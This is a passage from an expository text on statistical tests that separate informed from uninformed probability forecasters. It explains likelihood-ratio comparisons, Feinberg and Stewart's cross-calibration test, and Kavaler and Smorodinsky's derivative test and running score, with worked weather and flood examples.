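0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.2355 − 0.1532 = 0.0823.

Against one who says 60 percent, it is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.1079 − 0.0863 = 0.0216.

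The expected log odds reach 20 to 1 after about 36 days against the first rival and about 139 days against the second. Showing that the second rival is wrong takes nearly four times as long because he is half as far from the truth.

These are averages, and the actual odds vary with the weather. On day 36 there is a 47 percent chance that the odds against the 50 percent forecaster are above 20 to 1, and a 9 percent chance that he is ahead, in which case a tester who had fixed that date in advance would pick him. On day 139, the odds against the 60 percent forecaster are above 20 to 1 about half of the time, and he is ahead about one time in ten.

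| What the rival says when the truth is 70% | Days until the average lead is worth 20 to 1 | Chance that the tester picks the rival after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 2% |
| 60% | 139 | 16% |
| 65% | 532 | 29% |
| 69% | about 12,700 | 45% |

A forecaster who says 69 percent has almost an even chance of winning after 100 days, and it would take 35 years of daily forecasts for the average lead against him to reach 20 to 1. This is acceptable to a tester with a tolerance of 5 points, because the theorem allows such a forecaster to win. The theorem guarantees that the winner's forecasts were good, but a forecaster can make good forecasts through luck or imitation, or while knowing a little less than his rival. When the forecasts differ on only a few days, the tester may even pick the uninformed forecaster by a wide margin if the weather on those days happens to favor his forecasts.

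### When a near miss matters

Whether a small error matters depends on what the forecasts are for. A 69 percent chance of rain is as good as 70 percent for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. But the theorem measures closeness by the difference between two probabilities, and a small difference can be serious when the event is rare.

Suppose the true chance of a flood is 2 percent each day and the uninformed forecaster says 0.1 percent. The gap is 1.9 percentage points, so with a tolerance of 5 points he counts as close to the truth every day. But he understates the danger by a factor of twenty, which is a large error for anyone deciding whether to evacuate a valley.

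The likelihood ratio exposes the rival faster than the theorem guarantees. Suppose the informed forecaster correctly gives a flood a 2 percent chance each day and the rival gives it 0.1 percent. Each flood then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 20 in the informed forecaster's favor. The natural log of the ratio grows by 0.041 a day on average, so the average lead is worth 20 to 1 after 73 days. If the true chance were 50 percent and the rival said 48.1 percent, the gap would be the same size, but the tester would need more than 4,000 days.

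But all of that gain comes on the days when it floods. On each day without a flood, the likelihood of the man who said 0.1 percent rises by about 2 percent relative to his rival's. A tester who planned to decide on day 30 would pick the wrong forecaster with a probability of 55 percent, the chance that no flood has happened yet. The probability of error falls to 13 percent at day 100 and about 2 percent after a year. The tester should therefore choose the date according to how often the event occurs, and a reliable verdict on a very rare event may take longer than a lifetime.

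The K exceptions raise a similar problem. The theorem counts the days on which the uninformed forecaster was far from the truth but gives no extra weight to the important ones. Suppose an unemployment forecaster repeats the consensus in ordinary months, when it is right, and has no idea what will happen in a crisis. If a crisis brings six months in which the true probability of a rise is 70 percent and he says 50 percent, the informed forecaster's expected lead corresponds to odds of only 1.6 to 1, and there is a 26 percent chance that the informed forecaster is behind. The uninformed forecaster has a fair chance of winning despite failing in the crisis, because six months are too few to distinguish a 20-point error from bad luck.

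Large errors can be detected from a much shorter record than small ones. If the same man had said 10 percent in those six months, the expected log odds against him would correspond to almost 500 to 1.

Every step of the proof also relies on one of the two forecasters announcing the true probabilities. The betting stall's prices are fair only because its owner knows the chance of rain. If he is also wrong, his rival's odds can rise on average, and the tester can conclude only that one set of forecasts fitted the outcomes better.

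## Cross-calibration, or checking each forecast against the rivals' forecasts

The likelihood test produces a single number that shows which of two forecasters is ahead. In the same year, Feinberg and Stewart proposed a test that passes or fails each forecaster separately and can test any number of them at once. They built it from the ordinary calibration test. Suppose that in certain months one forecaster puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40 percent and another puts it at 30 percent. Unemployment cannot rise in both 40 percent and 30 percent of those months. If this disagreement keeps recurring, at least one forecaster must be miscalibrated on those months, even if each is calibrated over his whole record.

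### The procedure

The tester divides the range from 0 to 100 percent into n equal intervals, where n is at least five. With ten intervals, the first runs from 0 to 10 percent and the second from 10 to 20. Each interval includes both end points, so neighbouring intervals share one.

1. All the forecasters announce an interval at the same moment.
2. Everyone sees the outcome and the intervals that the others announced.
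3. The tester files the period under its forecast profile, the combination of intervals that the forecasters gave.

An informed forecaster announces the interval that contains the true probability, or the lower of the two intervals if the probability lies on their boundary. An uninformed forecaster may choose his interval in any way.

For each profile, the tester keeps a count of the periods filed under it and the share f of those periods in which the event happened. Suppose that a forecaster's announcement in some profile is interval number l. It runs from (l − 1)/n to l/n, so its midpoint is (2l − 1)/(2n) and each end lies 1/(2n) from the midpoint. The forecaster passes the test if, for every profile that occurs infinitely often,

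lim sup | f − (2l − 1)/(2n) | ≤ 1/(2n).

The "lim sup" is the largest gap that f keeps returning to, or keeps getting closer to, as the record grows. For the interval from 40 to 50 percent, the formula requires f to end up no more than 5 points from 45 percent. The frequency may keep moving within the interval or settle on its edge. The tester ignores any profile that occurs only finitely many times.

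With one forecaster, the cross-calibration test is the ordinary calibration test, but with several it is harder to pass. Anyone who passes it is also calibrated, because his overall frequency for a given forecast is a weighted average of the frequencies in the separate profiles, and an average of numbers between 40 and 50 is also between 40 and 50. A calibrated forecaster can still fail the cross-calibration test. Statisticians have since adopted the idea, and *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2015) applies a version of it to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts.

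### An example with 1,000 days

Suppose the true chance of rain is 15 percent on 500 days and 75 percent on the other 500. The informed forecaster announces 10–20 percent on the first group and 70–80 percent on the second. The uninformed forecaster thinks the chance is 45 percent every day and always announces 40–50 percent. The table shows the average number of rainy days.

| Days | Number | Rainy days | Frequency | Informed forecaster | Uninformed forecaster |
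|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 450 | 45% | two different forecasts | 40–50%, fits |
| Profile (10–20%, 40–50%) | 500 | 75 | 15% | fits | 25 points too high |
| Profile (70–80%, 40–50%) | 500 | 375 | 75% | fits | 25 points too low |

The uninformed forecaster passes when tested alone, and a longer record would only make his calibration look better. He fails in both profiles when tested alongside the informed forecaster. Luck cannot explain the gaps, because the standard deviation of the frequency over 500 days is less than 2 points in each profile.

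The tester did not have to know that there were two kinds of day, because the rival's forecasts sorted the days. When a lone forecaster said 50 percent every day while the weather repeated dry, dry, rain, rain, the tester had to think of a further check, such as looking only at the days that follow two dry ones. The same sorting works when each forecaster knows something the other doesn't. In the earlier case, Nature picks one of two coins each day, and one forecaster sees the coin on odd days and the other on even days. The likelihood ratio between them has no trend, but both fail cross-calibration, because each says 50 percent on days when the other correctly says 90 or 10.

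The passing condition applies to an infinite record, so a tester with a finite one has to allow some margin. After the 1,000 days in the table, there is about a 1 percent chance that the informed forecaster's frequency lies outside his interval in at least one of the two profiles. The problem is worse if the true probability is exactly 20 percent, because he then announces 10–20 percent and the frequency is above 20 percent about half the time, however long the record is. He still passes in the limit, since the excess shrinks to zero. Excluding the boundaries would make the test stricter, which is useful when nobody is informed, but it could fail an informed forecaster.

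### When two forecasters can both pass

Feinberg and Stewart call two forecasts close if their intervals are the same or adjacent. Two forecasters can both pass only if their forecasts are close in all but finitely many periods.

Suppose instead that on infinitely many occasions their forecasts are not close. There are only finitely many profiles, so at least one profile in which the intervals do not touch must occur infinitely often. Each forecaster passes only if the frequency in that profile settles into their own interval. It cannot settle into both, so at least one forecaster fails. Both fail if it settles outside both intervals, for example at 75 percent when one said 15 and the other 45.

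If the intervals are adjacent, both forecasters can pass only when the frequency approaches the shared boundary. For example, if one says 40–50 percent and the other says 50–60 percent, both pass if it rains on half the days when they make those forecasts. Two forecasters who always agree may both be wrong.

Because the condition allows any finite number of disagreements, the test can miss differences that are obvious in the record. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, turn the test into a comparison. The tester names a forecaster as better informed only if he passes and his rival fails. This comparison is error-free, meaning that if one of the two is informed, it never names the other, though it may name neither. In one of their examples, the first forecaster is certain that day one will be dry and every later day wet, and the second is certain of rain every day.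 Day one is dry, and it rains every day after that. The second forecaster gave zero probability to what happened, so a likelihood test would reject him after day one. But both pass cross-calibration, because they agree from day two on and a profile that occurs only once does not count.

In their other example, neither forecaster gives any finite record a probability of zero. The first thinks there is an even chance that it will rain every day, and that otherwise the weather will follow the tosses of a fair coin. The second gives rain a probability of 1 − 1/(t + 2) on day t, which is 67 percent on day one and 75 percent on day two. If it rains every day and forecasts are grouped into ten intervals, both forecasters announce 90–100 percent from the ninth day on, so both pass. After 1,000 rainy days, however, the first has given that record a probability of one half and the second about 1 in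 500. The likelihood ratio is 250 to 1 and keeps growing as the rain continues.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky consider this a defect. They call a comparison reasonable if, whenever one forecaster gives an event positive probability and the other gives it zero, the test sometimes favours the first when that event occurs. An endless run of rain is such an event here, and cross-calibration never favours either forecaster when it occurs.

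### What an informed forecaster can rely on

By Feinberg and Stewart's Proposition 1, an informed forecaster passes with probability one, whatever law generates the outcomes and whatever strategies the others use.

The proof is a small extension of Dawid's theorem, which covers any rule that selects days before their outcomes are known. One such rule selects the days on which the informed forecaster said 10–20 percent and his rival said 40–50 percent, since both announce their forecasts before the weather is known. The true probability on each of those days was between 10 and 20 percent, so its average was too, and the frequency of rain approaches that average. The same holds for every other profile, and since there are finitely many, the informed forecaster is certain to pass in all of them together.

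A hostile rival therefore cannot make the informed forecaster fail. The rival can decide how to sort the informed forecaster's days into profiles, but must do so before knowing which days will be wet.

This argument assumes that the rival knows nothing about today's weather that the informed forecaster doesn't. In Feinberg and Stewart's model, the forecasters see only past outcomes and past forecasts, so nobody can improve on the true probabilities given that history. But if a rival in the two-coin example sees which coin Nature picked, the rival's forecasts sort the tosses into a group with 90 percent heads and a group with 10 percent. A forecaster who says 50 percent fails the test in both groups, even though that forecast is correct given the past tosses alone.

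### Why an uninformed forecaster fails

Proposition 2 concerns an uninformed forecaster who competes with at least one informed one. For any strategy he uses, including a random one, there is a category one set of laws outside which he fails with probability one, whatever the remaining forecasters do.

A category one set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, meaning that the sets in the union can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on. A set is nowhere dense if every region of the space, however small, contains a smaller region that has no member of the set. Two laws are near each other if they give almost the same probabilities to everything that can happen up to some distant date. The proof below uses ten intervals.

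1. The informed forecaster passes with probability one. The uninformed one can therefore pass only if his forecasts are close to the true probabilities from some day on.
2. If he has any chance of this, there must be some finite history after which he stays close forever with a probability of at least 60 percent. Otherwise, after every history, he would have at least a 20 percent chance of straying within some finite stretch of days. The future would then contain one such stretch after another. His chance of getting through 20 of them without straying would be at most 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1 percent, and his chance of getting through all of them would be zero.
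3. The number of possible finite histories is countable, because each day adds one of two outcomes and one of finitely many profiles. It is therefore enough to take one history, together with a minimum probability that the law gives to it, and show that the laws he tracks from there form a nowhere dense set.
4. Take any law in that set and a distant date. Construct a second law that is identical up to that date. From then on, rain is impossible whenever the first law gave it a chance of 50 percent or more, and certain whenever the first law gave it less. No interval is close to both laws. On the first day after the change, he is close to the old law with a probability of at least 60 percent, so he is close to the new one with a probability of at most 40 percent. The new law is therefore not in the set.

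Since the date can be as late as we like, there is a law of this second kind arbitrarily near every law in the set. Each law outside the set also has a whole neighbourhood outside it, because a forecaster who is likely to stray from a law is likely to do so by some finite date, and slightly changing the law's probabilities up to that date makes little difference.

The uninformed forecaster must commit to a strategy without knowing the law that generates the outcomes. The outcomes can fit his forecasts for a century and then stop fitting them. The informed forecaster will change his forecasts on the right day, but the uninformed one cannot foresee the change.

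Nobody can therefore fake the test. By the Baire category theorem, the set of all laws is not a category one set, so every strategy fails with probability one under at least one law.

### How small a category one set is

That conclusion needs only one law per strategy. Feinberg and Stewart make the stronger claim that an uninformed forecaster fails on most laws. Their claim depends on whether category one sets are small in a sense that matters to a tester.

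The fractions form a category one set on the number line because they can be listed and each is a single point, which is nowhere dense. Most numbers are not fractions, but every stretch of the line contains infinitely many fractions. Similarly, the sets of laws in Proposition 2 can have members arbitrarily near every law. *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005), from which Feinberg and Stewart take the notion of category one, acknowledges that its own category one sets of laws have this property.

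The more serious objection is that a category one set can have probability one. Feinberg and Stewart's own Proposition 3 gives an example. If a forecaster follows some law without randomising, the sequences of outcomes on which he is calibrated form a category one set, whatever the law is. But if the law is the true one, Dawid's theorem implies that the actual sequence will be in this set with probability one.

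Tosses of a fair coin show how both can be true. Consider the sequences in which the share of heads stays between 40 and 60 percent from the hundredth toss on. Any opening run of tosses can be extended so that it breaks this condition. If the first 100 tosses include 50 heads, another 400 heads in a row bring the share to 90 percent. Every sequence that starts with those 500 tosses is then outside the set, so the set is nowhere dense. The same is true if the condition applies from the thousandth toss or the millionth. Every sequence in which the share of heads tends to one half belongs to at least one of these sets, so together these sequences form a category one set. In a sequence that is typical in the topological sense, the share of heads swings back and forth between almost 0 and almost 100 percent forever. No one who tosses a fair coin will ever see this, because the chance of 400 heads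 in a row is less than 1 in 10^120.

If almost everything that happens can lie in a "small" set of sequences, the laws that govern real events might lie in a "small" set of laws. This possibility matters because an uninformed forecaster can draw up a list of laws, such as all coins whose bias is a fraction, or every law that a computer program could calculate. Each law on the list, combined with an interval, defines a check on his forecasts for the days when the probability of rain under that law falls within the interval. These checks form a countable list, and the random strategy of Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra satisfies all the checks on any such list. If the true law is on his list, he therefore passes cross-calibration against a rival who knows it, although he may need a very long record if the list is long. This does not contradict Proposition 2, because any countable collection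 of laws is a category one set.

Smallness in this sense doesn't prevent faking by itself, either. Feinberg and Stewart point out that a forecaster who doesn't randomise passes the ordinary calibration test only on a category one set of laws. Anyone can still pass that test by randomising. Foster and Vohra report that Olszewski and Sandroni used the difference between topological and probabilistic smallness to show that random forecasts can fake the first version of Dekel and Feinberg's test. Proposition 2 improves on these results because it also covers random strategies.

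Feinberg and Stewart defend this notion of smallness mainly by arguing that there is no alternative. There is no uniform probability distribution over the set of all laws, so a tester who makes no assumptions has no natural way to call a set of laws improbable. They add that nobody could establish from finite data that a law belongs to a nowhere dense set, because some law outside the set gives the same probabilities to all events up to any given date. The notion also gave the best bound on faking that anyone had proved at the time, and the bound applies with or without an informed forecaster. Dekel and Feinberg note that economists often regard a set as large if it is open and dense, and the complement of such a set is nowhere dense. They mention other notions of smallness but do not explore them.

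The argument from finite data also counts against the tester. If a finite record cannot show that the true law is inside the exceptional set, it cannot show that the law is outside it either.

A tester who makes assumptions about Nature can do better. In the two-coin example, no interval is close to both 90 and 10 percent, so the uninformed forecaster is certain to be far from the truth infinitely often and fails with probability one. The set of lists of daily probabilities on which he might pass is small in both senses.

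Stewart later took this approach in the test for a tester with prior beliefs. A tester who doesn't trust her own prior can choose one under which she would not learn the true probabilities quickly. The laws on which the test may reject an informed forecaster are then improbable under that prior as well as topologically small. Stewart argues that Proposition 1 guarantees more than most testers need. Suppose a tester judges each test by its worst case over a set of priors, and considers changing a test so that it always fails anyone who reports one particular law. The change can hurt her only if one of those priors gives that law a positive probability. She would therefore insist that informed forecasters pass under every law only if her set included such a prior for each law, which amounts to an extreme aversion to uncertainty.

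### The cost in data

Each additional forecaster multiplies the number of possible profiles by the number of intervals, and the tester must calculate a separate frequency for each profile that occurs.

| Intervals | Width | Profiles with two forecasters | Profiles with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | 25 | 125 |
| 10 | 10 points | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 5 points | 400 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 1 point | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

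The tester can reduce the number of profiles by using wider intervals, but larger errors can then pass the test. With ten intervals, a forecaster who thinks the chance is 41 percent every day when it is 49 percent announces the same interval as the informed forecaster and passes.

If ten years of daily forecasts from three forecasters were spread evenly over 1,000 profiles, each profile would have fewer than four days. After three days, the frequency of rain can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so it is certain to fall outside the interval of a forecaster who said 40–50 percent, even if he is informed. Forecasters who know something about the weather will probably agree much of the time and fill far fewer profiles, but the tester would still have to decide how many days a profile needs before it counts.

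An additional forecaster can also make a finite record less useful, even if he knows nothing. Suppose a third person joins the 1,000-day example and announces one of the ten intervals at random each day. The two profiles of 500 days become 20 profiles of about 50 days each. By chance, the observed frequency now falls outside the informed forecaster's interval in five or six of the 20 profiles on average. A rule that fails anyone with a single miss would therefore fail both him and the forecaster who always says 45 percent. The tester can still tell them apart by counting misses, because the one who always says 45 percent is practically certain to miss in all 20 profiles.

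There is also no general limit on how long the tester has to wait. Feinberg and Stewart show that if an uninformed forecaster is certain to fail in the long run, then by some finite date the informed forecaster's record is very likely to be better by a definite margin. That date depends on the law and on the uninformed forecaster's strategy. For example, the law may match the uninformed forecaster's forecasts for a million days before departing from them.

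Another reason is that the truth may lie just outside his interval. If the true chance of rain is 49 percent and he always announces 50–60 percent, he will eventually fail, but the frequency of rain takes about 10,000 days, or 27 years, to fall two standard deviations below 50 percent. With a true chance of 49.9 percent, it takes a million days. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) show that the likelihood approach avoids this dependence on the true probabilities, provided that the tester leaves out the periods in which the two forecasts were similar.

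Cross-calibration is also faster when the forecasts are far apart. With two forecasters and ten intervals, there are 72 profiles in which the intervals do not touch. After 7,200 days of such disagreement, at least one of these profiles must have occurred at least 100 times. In that profile, the true probability was always at least 10 points outside the uninformed forecaster's interval, while the standard deviation of the observed frequency is at most 5 points.

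## Choosing between the comparison tests

A tester who runs both tests on the same record can get two different answers. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster says 60 percent every day and the other says 10 percent. Neither is informed. The likelihood ratio moves towards the forecaster who says 60 percent, whose average gain per day is

0.5 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.4/0.9) = 0.896 − 0.405 = 0.49.

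His average lead is worth 20 to 1 after about six days. Under cross-calibration with intervals 5 points wide, the two forecasters announce 55–60 and 5–10 percent, the frequency of rain settles at 50 percent, and both fail. (With intervals 10 points wide, the first would announce 50–60 percent and pass, because the frequency settles on the edge of his interval.)

Whether it is more useful to rank two forecasters or to learn that both are wrong depends on what the tester can do next. Kavaler and Smorodinsky argue that a tester who has to act needs a ranking, since anyone who dismisses a lone expert falls back on their own beliefs, which may be worse. But following the higher-ranked forecaster can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50 percent every day, but the winner always forecasts more than 55 percent. Someone who cancels an outdoor event whenever the chance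 of rain is above 55 percent would cancel every day on the winner's advice. A tester who could postpone the decision or look for a third forecaster would rather know that both are wrong.

| | Likelihood test | Cross-calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Which of two forecasters is ahead | Pass or fail for each forecaster |
| If nobody is informed | Usually still picks a winner | Can fail everyone |
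| Time needed | K days of disagreement, known in advance | Finite, but depends on the law and the strategies |
| Where an uninformed forecaster fails | On at least one law for every strategy | On all but a category one set of laws for every strategy |
| Number of forecasters | Two at a time | Any number |

Feinberg and Stewart compare the two tests and concede that only the likelihood test has a uniform time bound. For disagreements of at least 10 points, the rough counts given earlier were 597 days for the likelihood test and 7,200 days for cross-calibration.

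Feinberg and Stewart count it in their test's favour that an uninformed forecaster fails on most laws, in the topological sense, whereas Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that he loses on one. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because he is also very likely to lose the likelihood comparison on those laws if he sees his rival's forecasts only as intervals, as in Feinberg and Stewart's model, and the tester waits long enough. The proof of their Proposition 2 shows that, outside a category one set of laws, his interval fails to touch the true one on infinitely many days. On each of those days he is at least one interval's width from the truth, and by Al-Najjar and Weinstein's theorem he is very likely to lose once there are more than K such days.

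The limit of two forecasters also matters less than it seems, because a tester can compute a likelihood for each of ten forecasters and rank them all. Nine uninformed rivals have more chances to get lucky than one. Each has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever leading the informed forecaster by 20 to 1, so the tester should demand a lead of 180 to 1 to keep the total risk at 5 percent, which takes about 1.7 times as long. Cross-calibration with ten forecasters and ten intervals has ten billion possible profiles, but unlike a ranking, it has some power against several uninformed forecasters who all try to pass.

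### Three conditions on a comparison

Kavaler and Smorodinsky start with what a comparison ought to guarantee and then ask which tests qualify. In their 2017 paper, a test takes the whole infinite record of forecasts and outcomes and returns one of three results: one forecaster (Ann), the other (Bob), or no verdict.

- The test is *anonymous* if swapping the two forecasters swaps the verdict. If Ann and Bob always make the same forecasts, an anonymous test can give no verdict.
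- It is *error-free*, as before, if it never names Bob when Ann is right, or Ann when Bob is.
- It is *reasonable*, as before, if it has some chance of naming Ann when something happens that she thought possible and Bob ruled out.

A test that never gives a verdict is anonymous and error-free, so the third condition is needed to exclude it.

Neither of the 2008 tests meets all three. The likelihood test is not error-free. Suppose the true chance of rain is 90 percent on day one and 100 percent on every later day. Ann forecasts exactly these chances, while Bob forecasts 100 percent every day. If it rains on day one, which happens 90 percent of the time, Bob leads by 1/0.9, or about 1.11 to 1, and he keeps that lead forever because the forecasts never differ again. The test therefore picks the wrong forecaster 90 percent of the time. If the true chance on day one were 99 percent, it would do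 so 99 percent of the time.

The verdict is acceptable by Al-Najjar and Weinstein's standard, because their theorem allows K days of error and Bob was off on one. It is wrong about who was informed, but this does not harm a tester who follows Bob from day two on, because Bob's forecasts are then the same as Ann's.

Cross-calibration is error-free but not reasonable, because it passes both forecasters who were certain of opposite weather on day one and agreed afterwards. This failure is more serious than the other, since a tester would surely want to know that a forecaster had said something was impossible just before it happened.

 

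### The derivative test

Kavaler and Smorodinsky propose the derivative test, which uses the likelihood ratio but sets a stricter condition on it. The test picks Ann if the probability Bob gave to everything that happened, divided by the probability Ann gave to it, tends to zero as the record grows. It picks Bob if the inverse tends to zero, and otherwise gives no verdict.

When the true chance of rain is 70 percent and the rival always says 50, the likelihood ratio tends to zero and the test identifies the informed forecaster. In the day-one example, the test is inconclusive if it rains on day one, because the ratio stays at 1.11. If day one is dry, which happens one time in ten, Bob's likelihood is zero and the test selects Ann. In the endless run of rain, the ratio grows without limit, so the test also decides that case, which cross-calibration could not.

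The test is error-free by the same argument as in the betting stall example. If Ann is right, the chance that Bob's odds ever reach a million to one is at most one in a million. The test names Bob only if his odds pass every level, however high, and the chance of that is zero if Ann is right.

To see that the test is reasonable, consider the records on which Bob's likelihood settles at a hundredth of Ann's or more. Any collection of these records is at least a hundredth as probable under Bob's law as under Ann's. So if Bob gives an event probability zero, the records of this kind in that event must also have probability zero under Ann's law. The same holds for a thousandth or any other positive fraction. Therefore, if Ann is right and the event occurs, the ratio of Bob's likelihood to Ann's is certain to tend to zero, and the test selects Ann.

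Their main theorem is that any anonymous, error-free and reasonable test that uses only the forecasts actually made must agree with the derivative test, with probability one under both Ann's law and Bob's, for every possible Ann and Bob.

1. The other test might name Ann on records where the derivative test gives no verdict. On those records the ratio settles at some number above zero, so if Ann's law gives them positive probability, Bob's does too. Then, if Bob is right, the other test has a positive chance of naming Ann, and it is not error-free.
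2. The other test might give no verdict on records where the derivative test names Ann. Bob's law gives those records probability zero. If Ann's law gives them a positive probability, a reasonable test must name her on some of them, and this one never does.

Many statisticians start from the likelihood ratio. Kavaler and Smorodinsky quote A. W. F. Edwards, who in 1972 took as an axiom that the ratio contains all the information in the data about the relative merits of two hypotheses. Kavaler and Smorodinsky instead derive the ratio from conditions that do not mention it.

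The derivative test also ignores any opening stretch of the record, as long as both forecasters gave what happened in it a positive probability. Dropping the stretch multiplies the ratio by a fixed positive number, which cannot change whether the ratio tends to zero. Kavaler and Smorodinsky want this property because a forecaster may know that the weather behaves like a coin and still need time to learn its bias. The theorem is stronger for tests with this property. Any such test that is reasonable and anonymous but differs from the derivative test almost certainly errs for some pair of forecasters. Their proof finds an opening after which the test is nearly sure to err, then replaces the forecasters with two who predict that opening with certainty and continue as before. Because the test ignores the opening, its verdict stays the same, so it almost certainly errs for the new pair.

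The allowance for learning is more limited than it sounds. Suppose the chance of rain is always 70 percent, and Ann knows it. Bob learns by Laplace's rule, which adds one wet day and one dry day to the record and uses the resulting frequency of wet days as the forecast. If 700 of the first 1,000 days are wet, his next forecast is 69.96 percent, yet the odds in Ann's favour are 28 to 1. If 7,000 of the first 10,000 are wet, the odds are 87 to 1. They keep growing roughly with the square root of the number of days, so the derivative test names Ann. But by then the two forecasts are almost the same, so a tester choosing whom to consult tomorrow has little reason to prefer her.

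### Why some contests end without a verdict

The day-one example shows why an error-free test needs a third answer, which is to name neither forecaster. If it rains every day, the record is compatible with both. A test that named Bob on this record would be wrong 90 percent of the time when Ann is right, and one that named Ann would be wrong every time when Bob is right, since his law gives this record probability one.

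Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove this in general. Suppose every event that Ann's law rules out is also ruled out by Bob's. If an error-free test were certain to name Ann when she is right, the records on which it does not name her would have probability zero under her law, and so under his. The test would then be certain to name Ann when Bob is right, which is an error. So an error-free test must have some chance of giving no verdict even when Ann is right.

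Classical hypothesis testing has no such third answer. It treats one hypothesis as the status quo, limits the chance of wrongly rejecting it, and keeps it unless the test rejects it. Two rival forecasters have no status quo between them, and the third answer allows both kinds of error to have probability zero.

The tester also loses little when the derivative test withholds a verdict. If one of the forecasters is informed, the ratio is certain to settle at a finite number, and the test withholds a verdict only when that number is above zero. In that case, the factor by which each new day multiplies the ratio must approach 1. This happens only if the two sets of forecasts draw together, so it hardly matters any more whose forecasts the tester uses.

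### When a perfect test exists

A perfect test would identify the informed forecaster with probability one. Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that such a test exists for a given set of candidate laws exactly when every two of them are mutually singular, meaning that some set of records has probability one under one law and zero under the other. Some pairs of laws are not mutually singular, so no test is perfect for all forecasters.

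Forecasts for two coins with different biases are mutually singular, even if the biases are 69 and 70 percent, because the long-run share of heads identifies the coin. Two forecasts are not mutually singular if one of two equally likely coins is drawn once at the start, and one forecaster knows which coin it is while the other reports the mixture. The odds against the forecaster who reports the mixture then settle at 2 to 1, so the derivative test never decides.

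If the days are independent, a theorem of Kakutani determines whether a perfect test exists. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50 percent every day and the rival's forecast on day *t* is too high by 20/*t* points, so that he says 70 percent on day one, 60 on day two and 52 on day ten. His errors shrink so quickly that the average lead against him never exceeds 1.15 to 1, and no perfect test exists. If his error is 20/√*t* points instead, he says 70, 64 and 56 on those days. The two laws are then mutually singular and the informed forecaster is certain to win eventually, but the average lead reaches 20 to 1 only after more than 20 trillion years of daily forecasts.

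When two laws are mutually singular, every reasonable test is perfect for them, even one that is not error-free. The likelihood test is reasonable, so it disagrees with the derivative test only in contests where the ratio converges to a positive number. Cross-calibration can fail to distinguish two forecasters even when their laws are mutually singular, as with the pair who disagree only on day one.

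### A running score

Kavaler and Smorodinsky admit that nobody can run a test that needs an infinite record, but they defend the infinite version as easier to analyse and as a guide to the finite one. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* they replace the verdict with a score that the tester updates daily. If *f* is the probability that Ann gave to everything that has happened so far and *g* is Bob's, Ann's score is *f*/(*f* + *g*) and Bob's is *g*/(*f* + *g*). Both scores start at one half. In the five-day example from the likelihood test, where the odds went from 1.40 to 2.30, the informed forecaster's score runs 0.58, 0.66, 0.54, 0.62 and 0.70. The tester may choose whose advice to take at random, using the scores as the probabilities.

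The score handles the awkward cases better than a verdict does. If day one is wet, the uninformed Bob scores 0.53 and Ann scores 0.47, and their scores never change after that. Against the forecaster who reports the mixture of two coins, the informed forecaster's score settles at two thirds.

Both conditions are now quantitative. An informed forecaster's score may settle below 0.05 with probability at most 0.05/0.95, or 1 in 19. If one forecaster considers an event less than half as likely as a second forecaster does, the second must see some chance that the event happens and that their own score settles above two thirds. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that the running score is again essentially the only anonymous test that satisfies these conditions, and it has the same kind of uniform time bound as the likelihood test.

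The word "essentially" matters because the theorem treats two scores as equivalent if they settle at the same value. A tester could report one half for the first million days, switch to the running score afterwards, and still satisfy every condition, so a tester cannot learn from the axioms how to read a record of any particular length. The case for the running score on short records rests on the bound from Ville's inequality, which holds every day. Under this bound, an informed forecaster's score has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever falling to 0.05.

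### Which conditions a practical tester needs

The strict error-free condition is too demanding for anyone with a deadline. If both forecasters have given the record of the first 1,000 days a positive probability, a test that then names Ann for good has some chance, however tiny, of making an error if Bob is right. An error-free test can therefore reach a final verdict only when a forecaster has given zero probability to something that happened. In the example of 70 against 50 percent, it could not reach one after 1,000 days, even though the odds by then are typically around 10^35 to 1.

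A tester should keep the graded condition and the option of giving no verdict. The simplest way to do both is to name a forecaster when the odds in their favor reach 20 to 1 and otherwise name nobody. When the forecasts were 70 and 69 percent, picking whoever was ahead on day 100 was little better than a coin toss. A tester using the 20 to 1 rule would almost certainly have no verdict on that day, which is right for forecasts this close.

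Whether a forecaster is reasonable matters in practice mainly because of forecasts of 0 and 100 percent. A single wrong one, even a typing error, makes the forecaster's likelihood zero and disqualifies them for good. If both forecasters make such an error, both likelihoods are zero and the running score stays at one half, whatever they forecast later. A tester can avoid this by treating every forecast below 1 percent as 1 percent and every forecast above 99 percent as 99 percent. For floods and other rare events, the limits have to be much closer to 0 and 100 percent, or they will hide the difference between forecasts of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

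An anonymous test suits a tester who has no reason to prefer either forecaster. A tester who already relies on one forecaster may want stronger evidence before switching to another. Kavaler and Smorodinsky describe a test for this second case, by Echenique and Shmaya, in which a decision-maker has an initial belief and is offered an alternative. The test uses the likelihood ratio asymmetrically, keeps the initial belief whenever it is true, and recommends switching only when doing so does not lower the decision-maker's payoff.

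All three conditions rest on the assumption that Ann or Bob is right, so none of them covers the forecasters who say 60 and 10 percent about a fair coin. A tester who doubts that either forecaster is right can instead ask whose scores have been better so far. For that question, *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* gives a range of plausible values for the difference in average score. The range stays valid however often the tester checks it, and it requires no assumptions about how the forecasts and outcomes came about.

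## When none of the forecasters is informed

A tester rarely knows that one of the forecasters she is comparing is informed. The guarantee for the likelihood test does not cover cases where none of them is, yet the test can still produce a clear winner. Suppose one forecaster gives a fair coin a 60 percent chance of heads each day and another gives it 10 percent. Both are wrong, but after 30 days there is a 95 percent chance that the odds favor the first by more than 20 to 1.

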